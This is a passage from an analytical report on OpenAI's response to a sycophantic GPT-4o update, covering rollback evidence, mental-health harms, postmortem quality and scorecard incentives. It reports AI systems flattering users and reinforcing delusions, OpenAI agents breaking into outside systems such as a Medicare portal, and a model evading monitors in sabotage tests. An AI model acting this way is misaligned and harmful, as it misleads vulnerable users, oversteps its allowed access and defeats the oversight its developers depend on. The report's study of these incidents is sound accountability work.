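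### How ChatGPT behaved after the rollback

In its first post, OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", but neither postmortem gives a sycophancy score for HH or GG. The early outside evidence is thin. After the rollback, a CNN journalist asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea "in a philosophical or metaphorical sense", then told her that no evidence supported it literally. Grok told her that she wasn't one. ChatGPT's answer was correct, if rather accommodating, but a single question can't show whether the model would resist a user who believed the claim. On 8 May Adler was still asking whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed".

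OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model in August, provides better evidence. It reports that OpenAI had also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use after the rollback. OpenAI evidently thought this version needed some correction, and it acknowledged in the same passage that a system prompt affects a model's answers less than further training does.

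For GPT-5, OpenAI used further training. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ones and used the score as a reward signal. Then it compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o in two ways:

- **Fixed test:** On a set of messages that could draw out a bad answer, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. Lower scores are better.
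- **Real traffic:** In random samples of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

The GPT-4o in this comparison was probably GG, the version OpenAI restored in April, or something close to it. OpenAI's release notes list no new version of GPT-4o between the rollback and GPT-5, only a change on 12 May to its instructions for making images, although the company doesn't announce every change. If so, the restored version was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement.

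OpenAI hasn't published a score for HH on the fixed test, which would show how much of the problem the rollback removed. If HH had scored a hypothetical 0.40, the rollback would account for most of the improvement, cutting the score by about 0.26 before GPT-5 cut it by a further 0.09. If HH had scored a hypothetical 0.18, the rollback would have cut it by less than 0.04, and the larger improvement would have come with GPT-5 in August.

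OpenAI's measurement of the improvement also has a weakness, because it trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score and then reported sycophancy scores as the result. If the training and the test used similar scoring, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the scoring could detect. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with HH, when it used thumbs clicks to both train and judge the model.

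### Outside comparisons of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

GPT-5 did better in most independent tests. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudoscientific ideas. Half ran on the ordinary ChatGPT website, with research assistants copying each message across by hand, and half ran through the API. The research assistants graded every answer for four bad behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

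On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, counting both its frequency and its strength. That is close to OpenAI's own figure, although the two tests measured different things. GPT-5 was only slightly better on the good behaviours, and the researchers concluded it was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

They also found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website. The website may add instructions or filters that the API lacks, so some of the website's protection may have come from them rather than from the model. A grader who relied on API tests, as most researchers do, would have misjudged how GPT-4o behaved for ChatGPT users.

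Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, compared the two models in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition instead of only recommending a crisis line. But it couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab that had previously worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still struggled when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

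*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) has a similar result on addiction. It rated whether each answer in 2,160 simulated crises improved or worsened the situation. Addiction was GPT-5's weakest category, with 71.6% of its answers improving the situation. Across all categories, that share rose as the crises became more severe, from 76.4% at the first stage to 93.0% at the fourth. The other models came from different developers, so the study doesn't measure how far GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4o.

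*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, on mental health conversations, using a ten-point scale. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on detecting a crisis (8.95 versus 8.03) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 versus 9.79). In a scenario about panic attacks, the safety score fell from 9.68 to 7.64. Empathy scores hardly changed, even though users had complained that GPT-5 felt cold. GPT-5-mini may not represent GPT-5 as a whole, but the result is a reason to check a fix for new faults as well as for the old one.

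By 2026, OpenAI's models were about as sycophantic as their competitors'. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models and placed GPT 5.4 around the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the worst. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work, so personal advice, which OpenAI had neglected in 2025, was still a weak point across the industry.

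### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's later figures show that the August release of GPT-5 left a good deal to fix. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) compared the August version with the October update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. An automated grader judged how many answers met OpenAI's standards.

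| Area | GPT-5 in August | GPT-5 after the October update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the August model's 73% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary users with severe symptoms. But the table suggests that a grader interested in vulnerable users should date the fix to October.

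Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and judged that the October model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on severe symptoms, 52% fewer on self-harm and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Their figures aren't directly comparable with the automated results, which use the August GPT-5 as a baseline. Even so, the automated failure rate for severe symptoms fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%, while the clinicians' 39% drop was measured against an older model that had done worse on most tests. I would be wary of a grade that relied on the automated scores alone.

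In the same post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

The Decoder put the number of people affected at about three million a week, the sum of the three groups. OpenAI warned that the groups overlap, so the true total is lower. The figures show how many vulnerable people a model update can reach, but not how many of them a sycophantic model harmed. Many users would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, and some may have received useful help from it. OpenAI also collected the figures after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default.

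### Reported harms and lawsuits

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension, and an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. It told a recruiter in Toronto that his new mathematical formula could break the internet and that he should alert national security agencies.

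The newspaper places these events across the spring and summer of 2025, so they can't all be due to HH. The cases are better evidence of what ChatGPT said to people than of what it caused. Some of its hundreds of millions of users will have a crisis for unrelated reasons while using it, and a collection of cases has no comparison group.

By November 2025 OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Their claims are allegations, and a transcript of what ChatGPT wrote doesn't settle whether its replies caused a death. In the best-known case, Adam Raine started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April, before OpenAI released HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended.

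HH therefore had no part in his death, and a faster rollback couldn't have prevented it. But ChatGPT's default model in the weeks before he died was GG, the version that OpenAI restored at the end of the month. That makes it hard to treat the few days of HH as the whole period of risk. It isn't evidence that GG caused his death, especially since the conversations began in March, when an earlier version was the default for most of that month.

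After Raine's parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This fault differs from the flattery that made HH notorious, because a model could give frank answers to single questions about business ideas and still fail someone who had been talking to it for hours. The Stanford team also found GPT-5 weak in long conversations. Restoring an older version couldn't fix this fault if the older version had it too.

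### GPT-4o's return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Thousands of users reportedly objected. Some thought GPT-5's answers were worse, and others said it was colder and that they had lost a friend. By 13 August OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

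OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model in April because its most vocal users hated it. In August, because vocal users missed a more sycophantic model, it brought that model back. The second reversal took about as long as the first. Both would earn a good response score if the score measured only speed and attention to users, although only the first reduced sycophancy.

There was a case for bringing GPT-4o back, since paying users had to choose it, free users stayed on GPT-5, and many people presumably liked GPT-4o for harmless reasons. By October OpenAI was also redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models, which would have protected some of the people who had returned to GPT-4o. But the people most attached to a validating model may also be most at risk from it, so letting users choose is a weaker safeguard here than for most products.

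OpenAI remained under pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing. In mid-October, Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would allow ChatGPT to be friendlier again. The same month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That kind of growth had earlier counted in HH's favour.

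OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT and did so on 13 February. That was 15 days' notice, compared with the 30 days it gave users of GPT-4.5 and the 90 it gave users of o3 in May 2026. In its release notes, OpenAI described the retirement as a removal of older models and didn't mention safety. It also said that nothing had changed in the API, so developers could go on using GPT-4o there. A grader shouldn't count the retirement as a late correction of sycophancy without better evidence of why OpenAI did it.

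### The attorneys general's demands

In December 2025, the attorneys general of many US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and set out what they thought an adequate response to sycophancy would include (Attorneys General, 2025). The group had 42 members and wanted the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

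In their letter, the officials ask companies to have documented procedures, with a record of success, for recalling a chatbot if they can't otherwise stop dangerous outputs. They also ask companies to publish a timeline for responding to incidents, and suggest 24 hours for high-risk outputs. Finally, they want companies to keep a public log of incidents and corrections, and to directly notify users who may have seen harmful outputs.

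The officials made a demand, not a legal ruling. They warned that companies without adequate safeguards may be breaking state laws, but they took the deaths they listed from press reports and court filings, and at least two involved chatbots from Meta and Character.AI. They also proposed their rules seven months after the rollback, so OpenAI could not have been breaking them at the time. Their list is still useful to a grader because it came from neither OpenAI nor a scorecard's publisher.

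Whether OpenAI would have met the 24-hour target depends on when the 24 hours start and what counts as a response. If they start when the rollout finished, Altman's public admission was in time, but the prompt change and the rollback weren't. If they start when the company recognises the fault, the prompt change was in time too. A published timeline would need to define both the start and the response, or companies could choose the definitions that suited them.

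The recall standard is easier to apply. OpenAI showed it could recall HH, but it left GG in place with a modified system prompt, and it later resumed selling GPT-4o after replacing it. It announced the April rollback through blog posts, release notes and Altman's posts on X, which fall short of the direct notice the attorneys general want. Someone who had stopped taking medication after HH's responses encouraged them to could easily have missed these announcements.

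## What a public postmortem is worth

Most of what outsiders know about the release of HH comes from OpenAI. Graders who reward the company for its openness are relying on its own description of its mistake, so they need some way to tell a useful account from one that only expresses regret.

### What a grader can check

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven ways in which incident reporting systems differ, including who submits and receives reports, whether anyone enforces reporting, and what happens after a report arrives. A company's blog post is weak on all three because the developer decides whether to write it, nobody can compel it, and no outside body has to follow it up.

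*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates the facts that belong in a report from the records a developer should keep and give to investigators on request. Scorecard publishers can't demand those records, so they can only compare the published account with release notes, users' posts, journalists' interviews and the developer's later conduct.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it graded the severity of incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR notes that companies often published very little about an incident, which made it harder to grade, and that much worse cases may have gone unreported or unnoticed. METR took 21 of its incidents from Anthropic's recent system cards and only three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may just have published more, so the difference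 doesn't show that its models misbehaved seven times as often.

For a faulty model update, a grader can look for six things in the postmortem itself. OpenAI's posts of 29 April and 2 May 2025 compare as follows:

| What to check | 29 April | 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline of the fault, its discovery and the response | Only that the update came out "last week" | Dates for the rollout, the prompt change and the rollback |
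| Cause, and the evidence for it | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Several changes combined, including the thumbs signal; no experiments |
| Who knew what before release | Nothing | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI considered holding it back |
| Why the review missed it | Nothing | No sycophancy test, and A/B tests without the right measures |
| Extent of the harm | 500 million weekly users; flattery can "cause distress" | More kinds of harm, but no numbers |
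| Commitments with dates | Several, none dated | Six, none dated |

The seventh check is whether the developer kept its commitments, and a grader can only make it months later.

### What OpenAI added on 2 May and what it left out

In its 29 April post, OpenAI treated the episode mainly as a personality problem. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let users choose among several default personalities, and look for ways to include "broader, democratic feedback". It did not mention that anyone at OpenAI had doubted the model before launch. Willison thought the most notable thing about the post was that OpenAI had put it on its news site at all.

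The 2 May post, published three days later, is valuable to a grader because in it the company described its release process and admitted that it had overruled its testers.

The two posts seem to differ on whether OpenAI had already been training its models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. On 29 April, OpenAI described the clicks as something it already used to teach its models. On 2 May, it wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since the company had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. The statements can both be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in a different way. But readers can't tell how new the practice was, and if earlier updates had also relied on the clicks, that might help explain why GG was sycophantic too.

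The most important fact OpenAI left out of both posts is that GG had been sycophantic too. It also left out the March emails and HH's higher return rate, and mentioned "usage patterns" only as one of the things A/B tests measure.

OpenAI didn't publish the wording of its emergency change to the system prompt either. Willison noted on 30 April that the company hadn't confirmed whether it had removed an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the longer post didn't settle the question.

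Neither post estimates the harm, even roughly. OpenAI didn't say how many people took part in the A/B test or how often HH flattered users after release. It could probably have estimated the second figure. By August the company was scoring random samples of real answers for sycophancy, and it could have scored a sample from the days when HH was in use. That would have shown how common the flattery was, though not how many people acted on it.

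The explanation of the cause was an "early assessment", and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a final one.

### Whether anyone flagged sycophancy

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a Slack channel that existed "to discuss this problem of sycophancy". If both accounts are right, they must refer to different times or settings, or use their terms differently.

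Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say when the team opened the channel. If it opened after the launch, the accounts don't conflict. But the journalists mention the channel before they describe the decision to release HH, and they present that decision as metrics overriding the team's impression, so their readers will naturally assume that the channel came first.

Both accounts could also be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it in the formal results of the hands-on tests. The channel may have been part of the wider internal discussion of sycophancy that OpenAI acknowledged in the same sentence.

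Or the testers may have described the sycophancy without calling it that, for example by recording excessive validation as a problem of tone.

None of these explanations fully justifies OpenAI's sentence. A reader of the 2 May post would think the testers felt something was wrong but couldn't say what. If the team had a channel about sycophancy before launch, at least some of them had identified the fault, and OpenAI's wording is misleading even if it is accurate.

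The evidence against OpenAI isn't conclusive. The employees spoke roughly seven months after the launch, when everyone knew what had been wrong with HH, and people easily remember their doubts as clearer than they were. OpenAI wrote within a week of the launch, but it had a reason to play down the warning. The company could settle the matter by publishing the date of the channel's first message and saying whether the discussion concerned HH.

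Until then, a grader should treat OpenAI's account of who knew what as incomplete, but credit the company for admitting that testers had doubts. The dispute matters more to the launch score, because overruling testers who had correctly diagnosed the problem is a worse error than overruling a hunch.

### The promises of May 2025

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and this is the promise it has most clearly kept. The GPT-5 system card, published three months later, included sycophancy scores. When OpenAI announced on 15 August 2025 that it was making GPT-5 warmer, it said its internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. So it was apparently testing small personality updates as well as new models. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future releases.

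A published score proves that OpenAI runs a test, but not that a bad result would stop a launch, which the company had also promised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This goes further than the promise in one respect, because it applies before OpenAI's own staff can use the model.

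However, OpenAI lists this process among its protections against harmful cyber actions, and none of the overview's seven main points concerns sycophancy. The alignment results it highlights are about whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authority. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger sign that behaviour can now block a launch, but a grader shouldn't assume that flattery would be enough.

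Of OpenAI's promises, the opt-in alpha phase has the least evidence of being kept. The company doesn't seem to have announced one for any update to ChatGPT's personality. But it had said only that it planned to use such a phase "in some cases", so nobody could prove that it broke the promise.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and its record on this is mixed. In August 2025 it announced a change that it called subtle, but the announcement included no scores and no limitations. OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-6 Astra, writing that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. But Astra was a major launch, and OpenAI was already publishing system cards for major launches in 2025. The promise was meant to extend the same candour to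 small updates like HH.

OpenAI has also looked for better ways to find faults after release, which bears on its promise to improve its tests. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using models to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, then to check whether ChatGPT caused it. The search covers only users whose settings allow it. OpenAI stresses that users' mood is not "a goal or optimization target", which suggests that it learned something from training on thumbs-up clicks. But this method would be poor at catching another update like HH, because flattery tends to improve people's mood.

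Outsiders can't check OpenAI's promise to give testers' opinions more weight. They would need to know what testers said before each release and what the company did about it.

OpenAI delivered the choice of personalities it had promised on 29 April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November 2025 users could pick one such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". A feature like this is easy to verify, but it does little for someone who likes being flattered and chooses a personality for that reason.

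### Postmortems from xAI and Anthropic

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised four days later and published an account that explained the cause better than OpenAI's did. The company traced the posts to an update that restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. It said it had run experiments to identify the lines responsible, and it published those lines. They included a statement that Grok wasn't afraid to offend politically correct people and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

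OpenAI published nothing comparable, but xAI's problem was easier to diagnose. Engineers can delete a line of instructions and see within minutes whether the behaviour stops, while OpenAI would have had to retrain GPT-4o several times, leaving out a different change each time.

xAI revealed much less about the other items. It didn't say why nobody caught the instructions before release, whether any employee objected, or how many offensive posts Grok made. It did promise to publish the new system prompt, which outsiders could at least check.

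xAI's earlier promises are a better guide to how much its account was worth. In May 2025, after Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, the company said it would tighten its review of prompt changes and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. Less than two months later, a faulty set of instructions got through and stayed live for 16 hours. A grader who had given xAI full credit in May for promising reforms would have had to take some of it back in July.

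Anthropic's postmortem of 17 September 2025 covers three technical faults that made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. Of the three companies' accounts, it best describes the extent of the damage. The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests to the wrong servers. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change later increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Roughly 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

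Anthropic also dated each fault and repair, and explained why it had been slow to diagnose the problems. Its tests hadn't picked up what users were describing, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't connect them with the change made that day.

OpenAI fell well short of the standard these figures set, but the comparison is a little unfair. Server logs show exactly which requests were misrouted, but they can't show which users took bad advice because ChatGPT had praised their plan. OpenAI was also admitting to something that might have harmed people's mental health, and a lawyer would be much more nervous about quantifying that than the drop in product quality Anthropic was admitting to.

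OpenAI's account is the only one of the three in which the company admits releasing a model despite its own staff's doubts. A scorecard that totaled the checklist items each company met could still easily rank Anthropic's postmortem far above OpenAI's. Publishing the result for each item would be better, because giving precise error counts and admitting a bad decision are different kinds of openness.

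### OpenAI's incident reports of 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI was explaining a fault that the public had already seen. Its reports on misbehaving AI agents in 2026 are a better test of its openness, because outsiders didn't know about most of the cases.

According to a company statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had until that year mostly treated misalignment (models pursuing aims or taking actions that their developer didn't intend) as a research question and described it in system cards. In July, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI followed normal practice for a security incident. It says it began working with Hugging Face immediately and told the public "the very next day".

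In the next case to become public, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but it didn't say what it had known or when.

OpenAI then committed to regular reporting. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The company called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Forlini also points out that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold cases.

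By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page covered 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, though the earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). All four reports added that week concerned events in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

Long gaps like these combine two delays. One case took place on 26 June, OpenAI discovered it in September, and the public learned of it in mid-October. More than two months of that gap reflect poor monitoring, and about a month reflects slow disclosure. A grader should count only the time after discovery against a developer's openness. Otherwise, a developer that searches its old records and publishes what it finds will look more secretive than one that never searches.

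The reports are fairly informative about when incidents happened but less so about their extent. In one, OpenAI reported 27 occurrences, while in another it wrote only that the behaviour had happened "many" times. It also withheld the name of a government website involved in a case it had marked critical.

Even so, the series deserves more credit for openness than the posts on HH, since OpenAI could probably have kept many of these cases secret. But press reports and an embarrassing leak came before the framework, so the company was not acting entirely voluntarily.

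### The delay in telling Australia

One of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to a website for Medicare statistics, run by the government agency Services Australia, in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages released to Australia's parliament. (The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to July in an early report by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but the documents put it in June.)

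| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The prime minister's office has been told | 19 September | 8 |
| Albanese announces the breach | 24 September | 5 |

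OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach, which was a failure of monitoring. It found the breach only by reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. The Australian government was largely responsible for the 13 days between the agency reading the email and the public announcement.

OpenAI failed at disclosure by letting 29 days pass and by how it then delivered the news. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The contents of the email would do quite well on the checklist. OpenAI explained how the model had got in, listed what it had read, said there was no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and offered a briefing. But Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called the manner of the notification unacceptable.

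OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and wrote that it "should have handled our response better". Jason Kwon repeated the concession to Australian lawmakers on 6 October, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

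A public postmortem should aim to be complete, but that is a bad reason to delay telling the victim, who needs to close the hole and can do so without knowing every detail. OpenAI had shown in July that it could be much quicker, when it contacted Hugging Face at once and investigated afterwards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 also has a section on external reporting of critical safety incidents, although the Medicare breach may not have met the definition.

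The six reports that OpenAI published on 16 September did not mention the breach, which its staff had recorded five weeks earlier. OpenAI has a good defence if a grader takes this as concealment. Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability only the day before, and the documents show that government staff were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Publishing then could have helped other intruders. OpenAI has no similar defence for not telling the agency between 12 August and 10 September, because a private phone call would have put nobody at risk.

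## Whether credit for fixes weakens prevention

OpenAI's handling of HH gave graders plenty of evidence, including a dated rollback, two public posts and a list of promises. If the company had listened to its testers and held HH back, outsiders would have seen no change in ChatGPT. Because outsiders can see repairs but mostly can't see prevented faults, a developer that breaks something and fixes it can end up with a better record than one that never broke it. A developer that notices this has less reason to pay for careful testing before launch.

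Nobody seems to have measured whether giving developers credit for fixes in AI scorecards weakens prevention. The closest evidence is about manufacturers, voters and hotel guests, and it only partly supports the worry.

### Rewards for repair in firms, elections and hotels

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) tried to explain why companies so rarely stick with programmes that would prevent defects. Over about ten years they did more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and oil, using interviews, observation and company records. Their title is a remark by an engineer at a car company.

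They describe a trap in which a manager who is behind on a target raises output at once by skipping maintenance and training, and the damage only appears months later. By then the company has more emergencies and depends on people who can rescue troubled projects. It promotes those people, who tend to favour others like themselves. One project leader told the researchers that the company's culture "rewards the heroes" and admitted that he or she had risen that way. An AI developer could fall into the same trap if staff who fix a public failure over a weekend get more praise than staff who build a test that nobody outside notices.

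The study explains well how this happens but doesn't estimate how much prevention it displaces. The companies weren't a random sample, and the theory began with two projects at one carmaker.

Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured a similar bias among voters in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They compared county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote, yet they estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to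 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The study offers little support for the idea that voters ignore prevention because they can't see it. Voters didn't reward even the largest preparedness projects, or those that started and finished within one presidential term. Their response to relief spending depended on who received the money. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared work such as clearing debris. The estimate for preparedness money paid to individuals was too imprecise to show whether voters would reward that too. Safety graders don't receive payments from the companies they grade, so this bias shouldn't affect them much.

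Later research also questions the claim that voters place little value on prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on a 2022 study, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. If so, legislators who expect no reward for prevention may neglect it even when voters would reward them. Developers graded on a scorecard could do the same if they wrongly believed that its reviewers cared only about dramatic repairs.

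The third body of evidence concerns customers. Marketing researchers speak of a service recovery paradox when a well-handled failure leaves customers happier than no failure would have. De Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, combined the results of 21 studies that had tested for it:

| Outcome after a well-handled failure, compared with no failure | Average correlation | Samples |
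|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | +0.125 | 18 |
| Intention to buy again | −0.072 (not significant) | 12 |
| Recommending the firm to others | −0.080 (not significant) | 6 |
| The firm's image | −0.084 (not significant) | 2 |

The increase in satisfaction is about a quarter of a standard deviation. It came mostly from hotels, where the correlation was 0.495, compared with 0.044 in restaurants and slightly below zero elsewhere. Some individual studies also found the paradox more likely when the failure was minor, was the customer's first with the firm, and was largely outside the firm's control. That last condition did not hold for HH, which OpenAI chose to release despite its testers' doubts.

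The difference between customers' satisfaction and their willingness to buy again may be useful to graders. Customers could be pleased with how a firm treated them and still be no more willing to rely on it. A reviewer who asks "How well did the company handle this?" is measuring something like satisfaction, while one who asks "How far would I trust its next release?" is closer to measuring willingness to buy again and is probably less likely to give a developer too much credit for a good repair.

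### The incentive as a formula

Say that a scorecard takes away *P* points for a serious fault and gives back *C* points if the developer repairs it. A developer that repairs every fault loses *P* − *C* points each time. If better testing cuts its fault rate from 20% of updates to 5%, then:

average gain per update = 0.15 × (*P* − *C*)

With a penalty of 10 points, the gain depends on the credit as follows:

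| Credit for a repair (*C*) | Average gain from better testing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 0.9 points |
| 8 | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 0 points |
| 12 | −0.3 points |

If the credit for fixing a fault equals the penalty for shipping it, a repaired fault leaves the developer's grade unchanged, so preventing it through better testing would not raise the grade. A larger credit would let the developer raise its grade by shipping more faults and fixing them.

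The credit can discourage testing even when it is well below the penalty, because testing costs money and delays releases. If a developer would improve its testing only for a gain of at least one point per update, a credit above about 3.3 points is enough to dissuade it.

Generous repair credit weakens prevention most at developers that reliably fix their faults. A developer that fixes only half its faults gains 0.15 × (*P* − *C*/2) from testing, so it still has a reason to test when *C* equals *P*.

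The formula also shows that two aims of a grade, describing developers accurately and influencing what they do, can conflict. A rollback can sometimes be good evidence that a developer is careful, as in the earlier probability example, where careful developers were much more likely to reverse their faults. But if a scorecard raised grades for that reason, developers could earn points by shipping a fault and withdrawing it, and a rollback would no longer be good evidence. A scorecard that is likely to influence developers may therefore have to give less credit for a repair than the evidence alone would justify.

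Developers care about more than points. HH embarrassed OpenAI in front of its customers, and harmful models can lead to lawsuits. The AI Safety Index leaves both *P* and *C* to each reviewer, and one incident changes the overall score very little, so the index probably has little effect on testing budgets at present. The formula matters more for a scorecard that customers or regulators use to make decisions.

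### Aviation's answer to hidden faults

Giving no credit for fixes is also risky, because a developer that expects only punishment may hide its faults. Repenning and Sterman found that in every one of the companies that rewarded rescues, engineers routinely failed to reveal serious design problems because they feared retribution. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", since each participant hid known defects in the hope that someone else's would come out first. Edmondson's research in hospital wards also suggested that people hide errors when they fear punishment.

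Aviation has tried to solve this problem with confidential reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

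The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and had NASA run it. NASA removes the names from reports before sharing them. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA found in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

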